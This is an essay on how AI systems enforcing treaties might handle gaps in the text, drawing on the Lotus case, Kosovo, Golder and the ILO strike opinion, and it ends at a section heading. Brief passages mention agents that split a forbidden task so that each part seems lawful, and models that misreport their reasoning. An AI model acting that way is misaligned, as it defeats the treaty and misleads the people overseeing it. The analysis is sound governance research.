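# Default rules for gaps and silences in treaties enforced by AI

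## What is a gap in a treaty, and what would an AI enforcer do with one?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. States use treaties to fix borders, limit weapons and share out fisheries. They mostly carry out these treaties themselves, because no police force has authority over them and international courts hear only disputes that states have agreed to submit. Drafters cannot provide for every event, and they leave some questions unanswered because they cannot agree on them. When a treaty doesn't answer a question that comes up, someone must decide what follows from the missing rule, and until now diplomats, judges and arbitrators have done so.

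Some lawyers now propose giving part of the work to software. An AI enforcer is an AI system that applies a treaty by blocking, flagging or sanctioning conduct. It would handle far more cases than any court does and could not call a conference whenever it found a gap, so its designers have to decide in advance what it does where the treaty has no rule. That instruction is a default rule, a rule that applies when the parties have not written their own. The enforcer can treat silence as permission (a permissive default) or as prohibition (a prohibitive default), supply the missing term from the treaty's object and purpose (a purposive default), or refer the question to people. No treaty is known to use such a system today, so the evidence on how each default works comes largely from courts, past treaties and experiments with contracts, and applies to AI enforcers only by analogy.

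### Gaps, ambiguous words and vague standards

A gap is a matter within a treaty's subject that no term of the treaty settles. It is easy to confuse with unclear drafting, which needs a different remedy.

An ambiguous word has two or more distinct meanings, and the reader has to pick one. For example, Canada and Australia might agree on a fee of a thousand dollars without saying whose dollars. A vague standard has a single meaning with unclear limits. The 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, for instance, requires the authorities to inform an arrested foreigner "without delay" of the right to contact a consul. An hour's wait is plainly acceptable and a year's wait plainly is not, so a judge must draw a line somewhere in between. In both cases the treaty contains a term that bears on the question, and the reader has to work out what it means.

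A gap has no such term. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal heard a dispute between France and the United States over their aviation agreement, which allowed airlines to change aircraft at listed points in the two parties' territory. An American carrier wanted to fly from the West Coast to Paris and change to a smaller aircraft in London. The clause was clear, but it did not mention London or ban changing aircraft in a third country. A majority of the tribunal sided with the carrier, relying on the rest of the agreement, the negotiations and industry practice.

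The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. Pirker and Smolka (2022), in *Five Shades of Grey*, found no established definition of treaty silence in the legal literature and treated it as a continuum, from plain text to text that has almost nothing to do with the question. Their example is a clause in the Hague rules on land warfare that forbids an army "to declare that no quarter will be given", quarter being mercy to enemies who surrender. Read literally, the clause forbids announcing that no quarter will be given, but not actually refusing it. International lawyers generally hold that it forbids both, although it has no vague word that could be interpreted to cover the refusal. A neighbouring clause of the same article forbids killing an enemy who has surrendered, which closes most of the gap. Software that reads one clause at a time will report gaps that the treaty as a whole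 does not have.

The number of gaps a reader finds also depends on which sources the reader may use. Quane (2014), in *Silence in International Law*, contrasted the international judge, who works from a short official list of sources, with the diplomat, who will cite almost anything, including non-binding declarations. The diplomat rarely finds a true silence, because some document always seems to bear on the point. An AI enforcer's designers would choose which sources it could use. If they gave it only the treaty text, it would find gaps constantly. Each declaration or resolution they added would remove some of those gaps, but the enforcer would then be treating non-binding documents as if they settled something.

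### Why treaties fall silent

A silence can come about in four ways, and the reason matters for what an enforcer ought to do about it.

The most common reason for a gap is that nobody foresaw the issue. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a scheme for sharing the minerals of the deep seabed but no comparable one for the genes of the organisms that live there, because its drafters did not anticipate that those genes would have commercial value. The parties to such a treaty had no view on the missing question, so an enforcer that supplies an answer doesn't override any decision they made.

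Some silences are deliberate. The parties saw the question and left it open, usually because they could not agree. The states that negotiated the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court listed poison, asphyxiating gas and expanding bullets among the forbidden weapons, but left out nuclear weapons because they could not agree on them. An enforcer that fills such a gap gives one side something it failed to win in the negotiations. The jurist Lucien Siorat, whose classification Quane revives, argued that where states have willed the silence, a court must declare a *non liquet*, a finding that the law gives no answer. Quane objects that this treats international law as fixed when it changes over time. States that were deadlocked when they signed may be close to agreement ten years later, and a court that looks only at the moment of signature will miss the change.

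Some omissions have a clear meaning. If a treaty lists five ports that foreign warships may enter, they may not enter a sixth. The treaty is silent about the sixth port, but strictly there is no gap, because the list settles the matter. Lawyers base this inference on the maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* (to mention one thing is to exclude the other). It would be simple to program, but it is unreliable. As Pirker and Smolka point out, an item may be missing from a list because the parties disagreed about it, wanted judges to decide it later, or could not have known of it. The maxim gives the right result only when the parties meant the list to be complete. To establish that, the reader has to investigate their intentions, which the maxim was supposed to make unnecessary.

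A treaty may also impose a duty without providing a body, procedure or measure for carrying it out. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but sets up no inspectorate to check that the parties have given them up. The banned conduct is clear, but an enforcer would have to ask who may investigate, by what method, and with what consequence. If it answers these questions itself, it enlarges its own powers.

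A single silence can belong to more than one of these kinds. One delegation may have foreseen a question and kept quiet, hoping to use the gap later, while the other never thought of it. The text doesn't show whether a silence was deliberate. Only the record of the negotiations might, and that record is often scattered or closed.

### The rules for reading a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets out the general rules of interpretation. Article 31 requires a treaty's terms to be read in good faith and given their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and any agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. Readers must also consider later agreements between the parties, their practice in applying the treaty, and other relevant rules of international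 law that apply between them. Article 32 adds the negotiating record as a supplementary aid, mainly for cases where the meaning remains obscure or the result is absurd. These rules are also customary law, so they apply to states that never ratified the convention, such as the United States. But every step starts from a term, so where a treaty has no term on a matter, there is no ordinary meaning to find. Older manuals had maxims for omissions, but according to Pirker and Smolka, the convention's drafters left them out because they could contradict one another and nobody could say which should prevail. International law also has no constitution that might supply a general rule for silence, which Quane regards as one of its peculiarities.

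### The treaty-following AI proposal

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025), from the research organisation the Institute for Law and AI, gives the most developed account of how software might apply a treaty. It starts from AI agents, which take an instruction in ordinary language and then act on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. A treaty-following AI is an agent that obeys its state except where obedience would breach a designated treaty. Such agents could make a state's promise to comply more credible. If state A can prove that its agents will not break the agreement even when ordered to, state B needs fewer inspectors in A's facilities, and A has fewer secrets to expose. How to prove this is an unsolved problem, since B must be able to check that A's agents are, and remain, the ones A promised.

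Maas and Olasunkanmi describe one simple way to build such an agent. Before it accepts a goal or takes a step, the agent writes out a chain of reasoning that identifies any treaty provisions the plan might breach and the plausible readings of each. If the text doesn't settle the matter, the agent ranks the readings using other norms of international law or the rulings of an arbitral body attached to the treaty. It then estimates how likely the plan is to breach the treaty and compares that estimate with an acceptable level of legal risk, which the treaty or the arbitral body may have set. The agent goes ahead if the estimate is below that level, but if it is above, the agent refuses and may suggest another course.

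By default, this design implicitly treats a treaty's silence as permission. The agent refuses an instruction only when it finds a likely breach, and there can be no breach without a term. If neither the treaty nor the further sources supply a term on a matter, the agent estimates a low risk of breach and follows the instruction. The parties could shift this default toward refusal by setting a very low risk threshold, but they would have to do so knowingly, and the agent would then also refuse lawful acts that come close to breaching a vague standard.

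To supply a missing term, Maas and Olasunkanmi rely on the part of Article 31 that brings in other relevant rules of international law, a method lawyers call systemic integration. The agent could fill a gap from another treaty between the same parties, or from general international law, meaning the custom and general principles that bind states apart from any particular treaty. But there may be thousands of relevant rules, and some of them conflict. One remedy they suggest is for the agent to search one body of law at a time, chosen by reasoning or at random, and stop as soon as it finds guidance. This would save computing time, but two honest agents working for the two parties to the same treaty could stop in different places and fill the same gap with opposite rules.

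A treaty that lists constraints on AI systems without giving the reasons for them encourages agents to look for ways around the list. Maas and Olasunkanmi therefore want the text to include the treaty's aims, so that an agent can use them to choose the reading that gives the treaty its proper effect. They also expect machine readers to make much longer treaties workable, which would let negotiators draft answers in advance to the exploits they can think of. They concede that longer texts may create new ambiguities and that no text can cover everything. For the remaining gaps, they propose a tribunal of human experts, which could rule on hypothetical cases before real ones arise and so build up precedents for agents to follow. They still doubt that agents will be neutral. A foreign ministry's lawyers look for a defensible reading that suits the ministry, and a state is unlikely to deploy an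 agent that never does the same.

A fundamental technical objection to this design comes from *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how legal texts define AI agents. The paper argues that a language model predicts the next piece of text rather than weighing legal risk as a judge would. On this account, an agent that reasons its way to a refusal is under no structural constraint, because its designers can only hope that the model will produce a refusal instead of a command. The paper locates real control in the surrounding software, in fixed permissions that determine which functions a program may call and sandboxes that isolate it from everything else.

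The objection is sound as a point about reliability, and Maas and Olasunkanmi concede much of it. They do not claim that a written chain of reasoning is the most robust method, they cite studies in which models misreport how they reached an answer, and they consider today's agents too brittle for direct use. The objection matters less for gaps, because hard controls can enforce a refusal but somebody must still decide what to refuse. A permission system, for example, has to do something when a program requests a function that nobody has listed. Security engineers commonly set such systems to refuse, which is a prohibitive default chosen by an engineer instead of the parties.

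### Restraint, flags and sanctions

A treaty-following agent applies the treaty only to its own actions and has no authority over anyone else's. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a treaty might also oblige each party to run separate agents at home to monitor and police others, such as private companies. An agent that only monitors flags a suspicious act and leaves the response to officials. An enforcer with powers of sanction responds by itself, for instance by cutting off a state's access to shared computing or suspending a benefit under the treaty.

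The harm from a wrong default depends on the AI's role. If the system wrongly treats a silence as a prohibition, a self-restraining agent makes its own state give up a lawful project. A monitor raises a false alarm, which leads to an inquiry and perhaps some resentment. An enforcer sanctions a state that has broken no rule, and that state may well retaliate. If the system wrongly treats a silence as permission, the order of severity changes, because a monitor that fails to flag a violation and an enforcer that fails to sanction one both leave the other party unaware of it, and that party bears the loss.

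Automation makes gaps matter more in all three roles because it removes leeway. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of more than forty scholars about AI agents that obey domestic law, the idea from which the treaty proposal developed. Participants worried that complete, automatic compliance could mean applying rules more strictly than legislators ever expected. They also discussed, but did not settle, whether such an agent should keep to a law's wording (textualism) or interpret the wording in light of its purpose (purposivism). Human officials can avoid that question by leaving doubtful cases alone or settling them informally. Maas and Olasunkanmi imagine agents that each make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, so a default rule would in effect set policy.

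### Two states and a cap on computation

An invented case makes the choices easier to compare. States A and B agree to limit the training of AI models. Training sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, by adjusting them repeatedly to fit data. More computation has generally produced a more capable model, so the treaty forbids each state to carry out, or allow on its territory, any single training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computation. The treaty defines a run as one continuous process that trains one model. Its stated aim, in the preamble, is to slow the growth of the most powerful systems. An AI enforcer has access to both states' computing records.

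State A then trains several models, each well under the cap, and merges them into one, for instance by averaging their parameters. No run has exceeded the limit. Merging takes little computation and involves no training, so it falls outside the definition of a run, and no other term in the treaty covers it. Yet merging is plainly part of the treaty's subject. Some mergers would produce a model no stronger than its parts, but others might produce something close to the model that the cap exists to prevent.

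The case could illustrate each kind of silence if its history were slightly different. The negotiators may never have thought of merging, or B may have proposed a ban that A refused, and both signed without it. An annex may forbid merging only for military models, which makes the omission of civilian models meaningful. Or the parties may have agreed that merged runs count together but not written down how to add them up. The operative clause is the same in every version, so software that consults only that clause cannot tell the versions apart.

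Treaty-following agents might not catch the manoeuvre. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that when several agents share a task, each may find its own part lawful and attribute any illegality to the others, even when all of them recognise that the likely combined result is forbidden. A could give each training run to a different agent and the merger to another. The merging case is worse because the treaty does not clearly forbid the combined result either.

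An enforcer with a permissive default allows the merger, in line with the *Lotus* principle that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. One with a prohibitive default blocks it, and would block harmless mergers too. One with a purposive default judges whether the merger would defeat the aim in the preamble and writes the missing term accordingly, though it may get this wrong. An enforcer that declines to decide refers the case to officials of both states, and while they deliberate, A's computers either run the merger or stay idle.

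## What did the Lotus case decide, and what does it say about silence?

Lawyers who treat silence as permission usually cite the *Lotus* case, which gave the *Lotus* principle its name. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided the case by a casting vote. The case was about a criminal trial after an accident at sea, and the judges did not have to fill a gap in a treaty.

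### The collision and the judgment

Shortly before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, which broke in two and sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, along with the captain of the *Boz-Kourt*, and prosecuted both for manslaughter. A Turkish court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds, and gave the Turkish captain a slightly heavier sentence. France protested, and the two governments agreed to take the dispute to The Hague.

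France and Turkey asked the Permanent Court whether Turkey had acted against the principles of international law by prosecuting Demons, and if so, which principles. France argued that Turkey needed a rule giving it jurisdiction, the legal authority to try the case, while Turkey argued that it had jurisdiction unless a rule took it away. The judges preferred Turkey's view, partly because the governments had asked which principles Turkey had violated, not which ones authorised it to prosecute. They also reasoned that the rules binding states come from the states' own free will, expressed in treaties or in usages generally accepted as law, and concluded that "[r]estrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

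The judges then looked for a prohibition. France argued that a state may not try a foreigner for an offence abroad merely because the victim was its national. The judges answered that the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which the law treats like Turkish territory for this purpose. France also argued that only the state whose flag a ship flies may try offences committed on board, especially in collision cases. The judges found no settled rule on this, since national courts had disagreed and governments had not protested when foreign courts tried their sailors. France pointed out that trials outside the flag state were rare and inferred that states had tacitly agreed to leave such cases to the flag state. The judges replied that this showed only that states had often abstained from prosecuting, not that they felt obliged to abstain. They added that they had looked beyond the parties'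 arguments and examined every precedent, writing and fact they could find.

The judges split six to six, and President Max Huber broke the tie in Turkey's favour. One of the six dissenters, Judge Moore, objected only to the article of the Turkish penal code behind the prosecution, so the rest of the majority's reasoning had more support than the vote suggests. Another dissenter, Judge Loder, contributed much to the broad formula now associated with the case. He restated Turkey's argument as the claim that "every door is open unless it is closed by treaty or by established Custom", and regretted that his colleagues had accepted it. The majority had written about independence in general terms but applied them only to jurisdiction. They added that even on France's view of the law they would have had to look for a prohibition, since France would first have to prove the custom on which its view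 rested.

The majority also set a prohibitive default, which they stated before the permissive one now named after the case. They held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless some rule permits it. If the law is silent about such an act, the act is prohibited.

States disliked the outcome and later reversed it. Serdy (2026), a law-of-the-sea scholar who defends the judgment, lists three treaties, from 1952, 1958 and 1982, that allow only the flag state or the accused's own state to prosecute after a collision on the high seas. He separates the broad principle from a narrower rule about collisions, and argues that one can accept the narrow rule, and so the result, without the principle. He finds some support in a 2020 arbitration between Italy and India over Italian soldiers who, while guarding a merchant ship, shot two Indian fishermen they mistook for pirates.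 The 1982 treaty reserves jurisdiction over collisions and other "incidents of navigation" to those states, but the tribunal held that the shooting fell outside those words and that India had jurisdiction alongside Italy.

### A clause that pointed to other law

Article 15 of the 1923 Convention of Lausanne, the treaty between Turkey and France that applied to the case, required all questions of jurisdiction to "be decided in accordance with the principles of international law". The judges read this as a reference to general international law, and the rest of the judgment is about what that law contained.

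During negotiations over the clause, Turkey proposed wording that would have let it try foreigners for some crimes committed in third countries. Britain refused, and France and Italy expressed reservations. The drafters also dropped an earlier text that would have limited Turkey's jurisdiction to crimes committed on its own soil. They kept the reference to international law, on which everyone could agree. Judge Weiss argued in dissent that because Article 15 did not mention crimes committed abroad, the parties had not recognised any jurisdiction over them. The majority answered that both proposals had failed, so the omission favoured neither side.

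Weiss's argument is the closest the case comes to a dispute about treaty silence, and it favours reading silence as prohibition. The majority rejected it and looked for the answer in another body of law, to which the clause referred. They did not infer that the treaty permitted whatever it left out.

France and Turkey had not agreed on any limit to their criminal jurisdiction over collisions. States A and B, by contrast, in the example of the cap on computation, have already restricted themselves on the subject in dispute and written down why. An AI enforcer can reasonably start from the principle that restrictions cannot be presumed, but that principle does not establish how far the restriction A and B accepted extends, so it cannot settle whether A may merge its models.

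### Three premises

Written out as an argument, the *Lotus* principle has three premises:

1. International law binds a state only if that state has consented.
2. The state has not consented to a prohibition on the act in question.
3. A state under no prohibition is free to act.

The claim about consent has held up least well. Even in 1927 the judges spoke of usages "generally accepted", which requires less than the agreement of every state. Vöhringer (2021) collects later evidence against the claim in *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law*. Customary rules can bind a state that never assented to them. In theory a state can escape a new custom by objecting persistently while it forms, but few governments have the staff to watch for every emerging rule. The ban on torture binds even a state that has never supported it or ratified a convention against torture. The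 UN Security Council can impose obligations on states that had no vote on them. These states arguably consented in the abstract when they joined the United Nations, and Vöhringer concedes the formal point, but that consent covers decisions nobody foresaw when it was given.

Serdy, a former government official, reckons that states accept the consent theory 98 per cent of the time and abandon it mainly when they are suing somebody. That may well describe how governments talk, but it doesn't help an enforcer much, because a single prohibition that binds without consent is enough to make an act unlawful. The consent theory is closer to the truth for treaties alone, since a state takes on a treaty's obligations by joining it.

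Whether a state has consented to a prohibition depends on how one interprets what it signed. A never explicitly agreed to a ban on merging models, but it did agree to a cap on training. Someone must interpret that cap in light of its purpose before concluding that A's consent doesn't extend to merging. A program that reports that A never consented because the word "merge" isn't in the text assumes, without interpreting the cap, that it doesn't cover merging.

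The step from "no prohibition" to "freedom" drew the sharpest criticism at the time. Quane recounts Judge Nyholm's complaint that his colleagues had demanded proof of custom for France's rule but offered none for their own. Loder thought sovereignty supported the opposite conclusion, since a state's independence means no other state's criminal law can apply on its territory. Both sides could argue from independence, because any freedom Turkey had to try Demons reduced France's control over a French officer. Likewise, A's freedom to merge its models exposes B to whatever the merged model can do.

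The best argument for this step is practical. The Permanent Court warned that if states had to cite a universally accepted rule before exercising jurisdiction, their courts would often be unable to act. Vöhringer, drawing on An Hertogen's 2015 article "Letting *Lotus* Bloom", adds that if states needed permission for everything, a government facing an unexpected pandemic would have to wait for a new rule before it could respond. This is a strong objection to a prohibitive default across all of international law, but a much weaker one to a default confined to a single treaty. If the compute treaty blocked every unlisted way of building a large model, the parties would lose some useful projects, but they could still respond to a pandemic by closing their borders or buying vaccines.

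### What survives of the principle

Scholars disagree about whether the principle is still law, and part of their disagreement is over what the name refers to. Vöhringer drops the claim about consent but keeps the presumption that a state's conduct is lawful. On his account, a lawyer still starts from that presumption and then looks for a prohibition, which may come from custom, a Security Council resolution or even morality.

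He relies mainly on the later practice of the International Court of Justice. In 1951 the Court heard a dispute over a refugee. Colombia had unlawfully granted him diplomatic asylum, and Peru wanted him back. The convention between the two states had no definite rule on whether Colombia must surrender him. The Court held that it could not read an obligation into this silence, and left the matter to political judgement. In 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, it held that no rules limit a state's level of armaments except those the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise". The asylum case is the better precedent for a treaty enforcer, because the gap was in a treaty. It also shows that a permissive answer may settle little, since Colombia did not have to hand the man over but the two governments still had to decide what to do with him.

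In an earlier article, Hugh Handeyside drew the opposite conclusion from the case law. He took the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons as a sign that it had rejected the presumption, because the Court left open a question that the presumption would have answered. Vöhringer replies that the Court had already found a general prohibition and was unsure only about an exception to it, so there was no silence for the presumption to fill. Vöhringer seems to be right about this opinion, but a court that follows the presumption so faithfully might be expected to cite it by name, and he notes that the Court is reluctant to do so.

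A state today generally needs a recognised link, such as territory or nationality, before its laws can cover conduct abroad. That seems to reverse *Lotus* in the field where the case arose. Vöhringer answers that requiring permission is logically the same as prohibiting action without it, so the presumption survives but is subject to a very wide prohibition. The logic is sound, but it lets the principle coexist with a prohibitive default in any particular field, and the default in its own field is what an enforcer has to determine.

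Hulsroj (2024), in *The emptiness at the heart of international law*, would discard the Lotus principle. He argues that the founders of the Permanent Court intended its judges to balance the states' interests equitably when they could find no specific rule, and he wants the International Court to restore that practice through an advisory opinion. This would replace a presumption that anyone can apply with a judgement about fairness, so an AI enforcer would have to write the missing rule itself.

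Kolb (2025), in *Les coordonnées juridiques du principe du Lotus*, examines when one can say that the law contains no prohibition, what sort of permission follows, and how far a state's freedom extends beyond its territory. Programmers would need answers to all three questions before they could turn the Lotus principle into an instruction.

### Kosovo and the meaning of "not prohibited"

The kind of permission became the central issue in 2010. Kosovo had declared its independence from Serbia two years earlier, and the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the declaration was "in accordance with international law". The Court replied that the answer depended on whether international law prohibited the declaration. It examined state practice and found no sign of a new rule against such declarations, in a passage reproduced in Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1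 Interactive key cases*. It also held, as Quane reports, that the principle of territorial integrity binds only states, and that the Security Council's resolution on Kosovo did not bar the declaration's authors from issuing it. The Court concluded that the declaration had not violated international law.

The Court's reasoning looked like that of the *Lotus* case, but *not liking lotus in kosovo* (2010), a blog post, pointed out that the 44-page main opinion never cites the case. Only one judge discussed it. Simma (2010), in *Declaration of Judge Simma*, agreed with the result but called the approach "an old, tired view of international law". He argued that the General Assembly had asked a neutral question and the Court had turned it into a search for prohibitions. The Court's answer, he observed, would have been the same even if international law had given Kosovo a clear right to independence.

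Simma's deeper objection was that conduct can fail to be prohibited in several ways. The law may regard an act as desirable, permissible or merely tolerable. In his view, a tolerated act is "not illegal", but that does not make it legal. International law may also be deliberately neutral about an act, because states have chosen not to regulate it or have not yet done so. He distinguished this from a *non liquet*, because a court can say with confidence that the law is neutral.

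Simma's criticism of his colleagues was a little harsh because, according to Quane, the Court expressly accepted that an act may comply with international law without being the exercise of a right. Yet the Court treated "not in violation" as a full answer to "in accordance with", so a reader of its conclusion could not tell whether the declaration was approved, merely tolerated or left unregulated under international law. Among the governments that made submissions, France, Ireland and others argued that only a prohibition could make the declaration unlawful, while Argentina, Cyprus, Romania and others required a positive legal basis. No government denied that international law can, in principle, be neutral.

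### Weak permission, strong permission and the closure rule

Philosophers of law have a more exact vocabulary for the difference. Georg Henrik von Wright, a Finnish logician, called an act weakly permitted when no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted when some norm allows it. Let N stand for all the norms that apply to a state, and x for an act such as merging models. Then:

- x is weakly permitted if N contains no norm that forbids x;
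- x is strongly permitted if N contains a norm that allows x.

The Argentine legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin used this distinction to criticise the maxim that whatever is not prohibited is permitted. If "permitted" means weakly permitted, the maxim is true in every legal system but trivial, since it means only that what is not prohibited is not prohibited. If it means strongly permitted, the maxim is substantive, but false wherever the norms neither forbid an act nor allow it. To make it true, someone with authority must add a closure rule, a norm that assigns a status to every act the other norms leave out. A closure rule can be permissive ("whatever the other norms do not forbid is allowed") or prohibitive ("whatever the other norms do not allow is forbidden"), and logic gives no reason to prefer either.

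Much of the argument over *Lotus* is about which meaning the judges intended. Quane contrasts two readings. On the common one, the law itself grants the freedom. The legal theorist Jörg Kammerhofer thinks the judges meant only that where there is no law, there is no law. His example is sharpening a pencil, which international law does not forbid, though it would be odd to say that the law permits it. On his reading, *Lotus* contains no closure rule, so an enforcer's designers cannot take one from it. For silence to count as permission, the parties to the treaty would have to agree that it does.

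Suppose A merges its models and B, alarmed, stops selling it computer chips. If the treaty is silent on merging, A has only a weak permission, which doesn't oblige B to help with the merger or even tolerate it. The treaty may not regulate B's embargo either. If the treaty gave A a right to merge, A could complain that B was punishing it for exercising that right. An enforcer that treated the silence as a right would therefore change the bargain in A's favour.

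Serdy also warns against inferring from "nothing forbids this" that "other obligations no longer apply". If the treaty required each state to report its most powerful models, A would have to report the merged model even if it was free to make it. An enforcer that marked the merger as permitted and stopped checking would miss a failure to report the model.

### The two-step check

Weak permission always depends on which norms one has searched. The treaty is only part of N, so an act that the treaty doesn't forbid may still be unlawful. Before applying its default rule, an enforcer therefore has to check whether the treaty, read as a whole and in the light of its purpose, forbids the act. If it doesn't, the enforcer has to check whether general international law does, and should also check any other obligation that binds the state, such as a Security Council resolution. There is a silence for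 the default rule to resolve only if neither search finds a prohibition.

Three versions of A's conduct show what each search contributes:

| What A does | Does the treaty forbid it? | Does general international law forbid it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains one model in a run above the cap | Yes | No need to ask | Breach of the treaty |
| Sends agents into a data centre in B, copies a model without B's consent, and merges it with its own | No | Yes, because A has exercised its power on B's territory | Unlawful, though not under the treaty |
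| Merges its own models at home | No, unless the cap's purpose extends to merging | Probably not | Weak permission, and the default applies |

An AI that reads only the treaty text would treat the merger with the stolen model like the merger at home, because neither involves a run above the cap and the treaty has no term about where a model's parameters come from. A has broken the rule that the Permanent Court called the "first and foremost" restriction on a state, but the drafters of a treaty on computation would have had no reason to repeat that rule. Such an AI could not have decided the *Lotus* case either, since Article 15 only referred to law found elsewhere. Detecting the breach doesn't authorise the enforcer to punish it. If its mandate covers only the treaty, it can only report what it has found.

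The second search probably finds no limit on the merger at home. If powerful models resemble armaments in this respect, the Nicaragua judgment suggests that the only limits on them are those A has accepted. The answer then depends on the treaty and whatever default its parties have chosen.

General international law is harder to search than a treaty because much of it is unwritten. The judges in 1927 had to weigh conflicting decisions from several countries and decide what the absence of protests meant. A language model might easily repeat France's mistake about the rarity of prosecutions. If the records it reads show that states hardly ever do something, it may infer a rule against doing it, when the states may have had no occasion or no wish to. The opposite error is to take a failed search as proof that no prohibition exists. An enforcer that reports "no prohibition found" and lists the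 sources it searched claims less than one that reports "permitted", and B's lawyers can use the list to look for any rule it missed.

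## How do courts fill a gap from a treaty's purpose, and when do they refuse?

The first search in the two-step check, reading the treaty as a whole and in light of its purpose, sometimes produces an unwritten rule. Courts have long found such rules, usually while denying that they were adding anything. In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, an advisory opinion of 21 May 2026, the International Court of Justice held by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike, though its text never mentions strikes. An enforcer that fills gaps from a treaty's purpose by default would have to follow the courts' reasoning and learn when they refuse to go further.

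### From purpose to missing term

The Vienna Convention's general rule of interpretation lists several materials, and the International Court of Justice treats their use as "a single combined operation". Judges who supply a missing term nevertheless tend to reason in a recognisable order:

1. They identify the treaty's object and purpose from its preamble, its title and what its clauses have in common.
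2. They ask which unwritten term the written ones need in order to work.
3. They check that term against the rest of the text, the parties' later practice and other law that applies between them.
4. They stop if the term would change something the parties wrote.

Merging models lets a state get round the cap on computation, which defeats the aim in the preamble. The written limit therefore seems to need a further term, perhaps that neither state may merge models whose combined training used more computation than the cap allows. The enforcer would then look for evidence against this term. If both states had openly merged large models for years and neither had complained, the term would probably be wrong. Finally, the enforcer would compare the term with the treaty's definition of a training run.

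The second step rests on the principle of effectiveness, which lawyers often cite as *ut res magis valeat quam pereat* (let the thing have effect rather than perish). In its modest form, the principle requires a reader to avoid interpretations that leave a clause without effect. A more ambitious form requires the reader to choose whichever interpretation best achieves the treaty's aim, and this has no natural limit. For example, halving the cap that A and B agreed on would further slow the growth of powerful systems, but no court would do it. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the Vienna Convention, explained in 1966 that the duties to interpret a treaty in good faith and in light of its object and purpose already covered whatever was sound in the principle. The commission did not give effectiveness its own article, partly because it feared that doing so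 would encourage people to stretch the meaning of treaties.

### Golder and the right to go to court

In *Golder v United Kingdom* (1975), the European Court of Human Rights used the modest form. A prison officer had accused Sidney Golder, a prisoner on the Isle of Wight, of taking part in a disturbance. The authorities did not pursue the charge, but Golder wanted to sue the officer for libel, and the Home Secretary refused to let him consult a solicitor. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time when their civil rights are being determined. It does not mention a right to bring a case.

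The British government argued that Article 6 regulates only proceedings already under way. Nine of the twelve judges disagreed because, on that reading, a state could abolish its courts, or bar them from hearing whole classes of claim, without breaching the article. They wrote that fairness and speed in a trial are "of no value at all if there are no judicial proceedings". The judges also found support in the preamble's reference to the rule of law and in a general principle of law that a person must be able to put a civil claim before a judge. They added that the right of access has implied limits, but declined to work out a general theory of those limits.

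Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, who had earlier written reports on treaty law for the International Law Commission, dissented. He argued that a rule about how trials are run applies only once there is a trial and doesn't give anyone a right to start one. The drafters had expressly let detained people challenge their detention in court elsewhere in the Convention, so they knew how to grant access when they wanted to. He also thought that judges should be cautious in interpreting a treaty that reached so far into states' domestic affairs, and that governments should add the right themselves if it was desirable.

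The majority had a good argument, because the written guarantee of a fair hearing would be worth very little without an unwritten right of access to a court. But the argument does not fully support their conclusion. Britain had not abolished libel actions, and Golder could have brought his after his release. To find a breach, the judges also had to accept that even a temporary obstacle can violate the right, which does not follow from the need to have courts at all.

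### How the Court read strikes into Convention No. 87

The strike case was harder because a treaty on trade unions can accomplish a lot without protecting strikes. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all have votes, adopted Convention No. 87 in 1948 to protect freedom of association. Its supervisory committees gradually came to hold that the convention covers strikes. The Committee of Experts wrote in 1959 that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention, and in 1992 that the right to organise activities "includes recourse to strikes". Employers' representatives have challenged that view since 1989. In 2012 the dispute became so bitter that the committee that reviews breaches of ILO conventions discussed none that year. According to the ILO's *Request for Advisory Opinion*, its governing body voted by 33 to 21, with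 two abstentions, to send the question to the International Court of Justice in The Hague.

The International Court of Justice first declined to infer anything from the absence of the word "strike". Under its earlier decisions, an omission counts as an exclusion only when the text, context and purpose all support that reading, so the *expressio unius* maxim created no presumption in the employers' favour. The judges then read three articles together. Article 2 lets workers and employers form organisations, Article 10 defines these as bodies for furthering and defending their members' interests, and Article 3 gives them the right "to organise their administration and activities and to formulate their programmes". A strike is a temporary stoppage or slowdown that workers use to press or resist demands. The judges concluded that it is "capable of falling within" the ordinary meaning of "activities".

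The judges found two limits in the convention. Organisations must respect the law of the land, and each state decides how far the guarantees apply to its armed forces and police. Neither limit excludes strikes from the guarantees. The judges took the convention's purpose from its preamble, which presents freedom of association as a means of improving labour conditions, and observed that striking is one of workers' main tools for improving them.

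On this reasoning there was no gap, because the broad word "activities" already covered strikes. Judge Peter Tomka disagreed. He believed the convention protects the "formation, autonomy and internal administration" of organisations and leaves out particular forms of economic action, as UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) reports. Bogg (2026), in *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice*, accepts the result and calls the method teleological, or driven by purpose. That description seems better, because "activities" could include both strikes and riots, and only the treaty's purpose explains why it covers strikes but not riots.

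### Practice, other treaties and the silence of Saint Lucia

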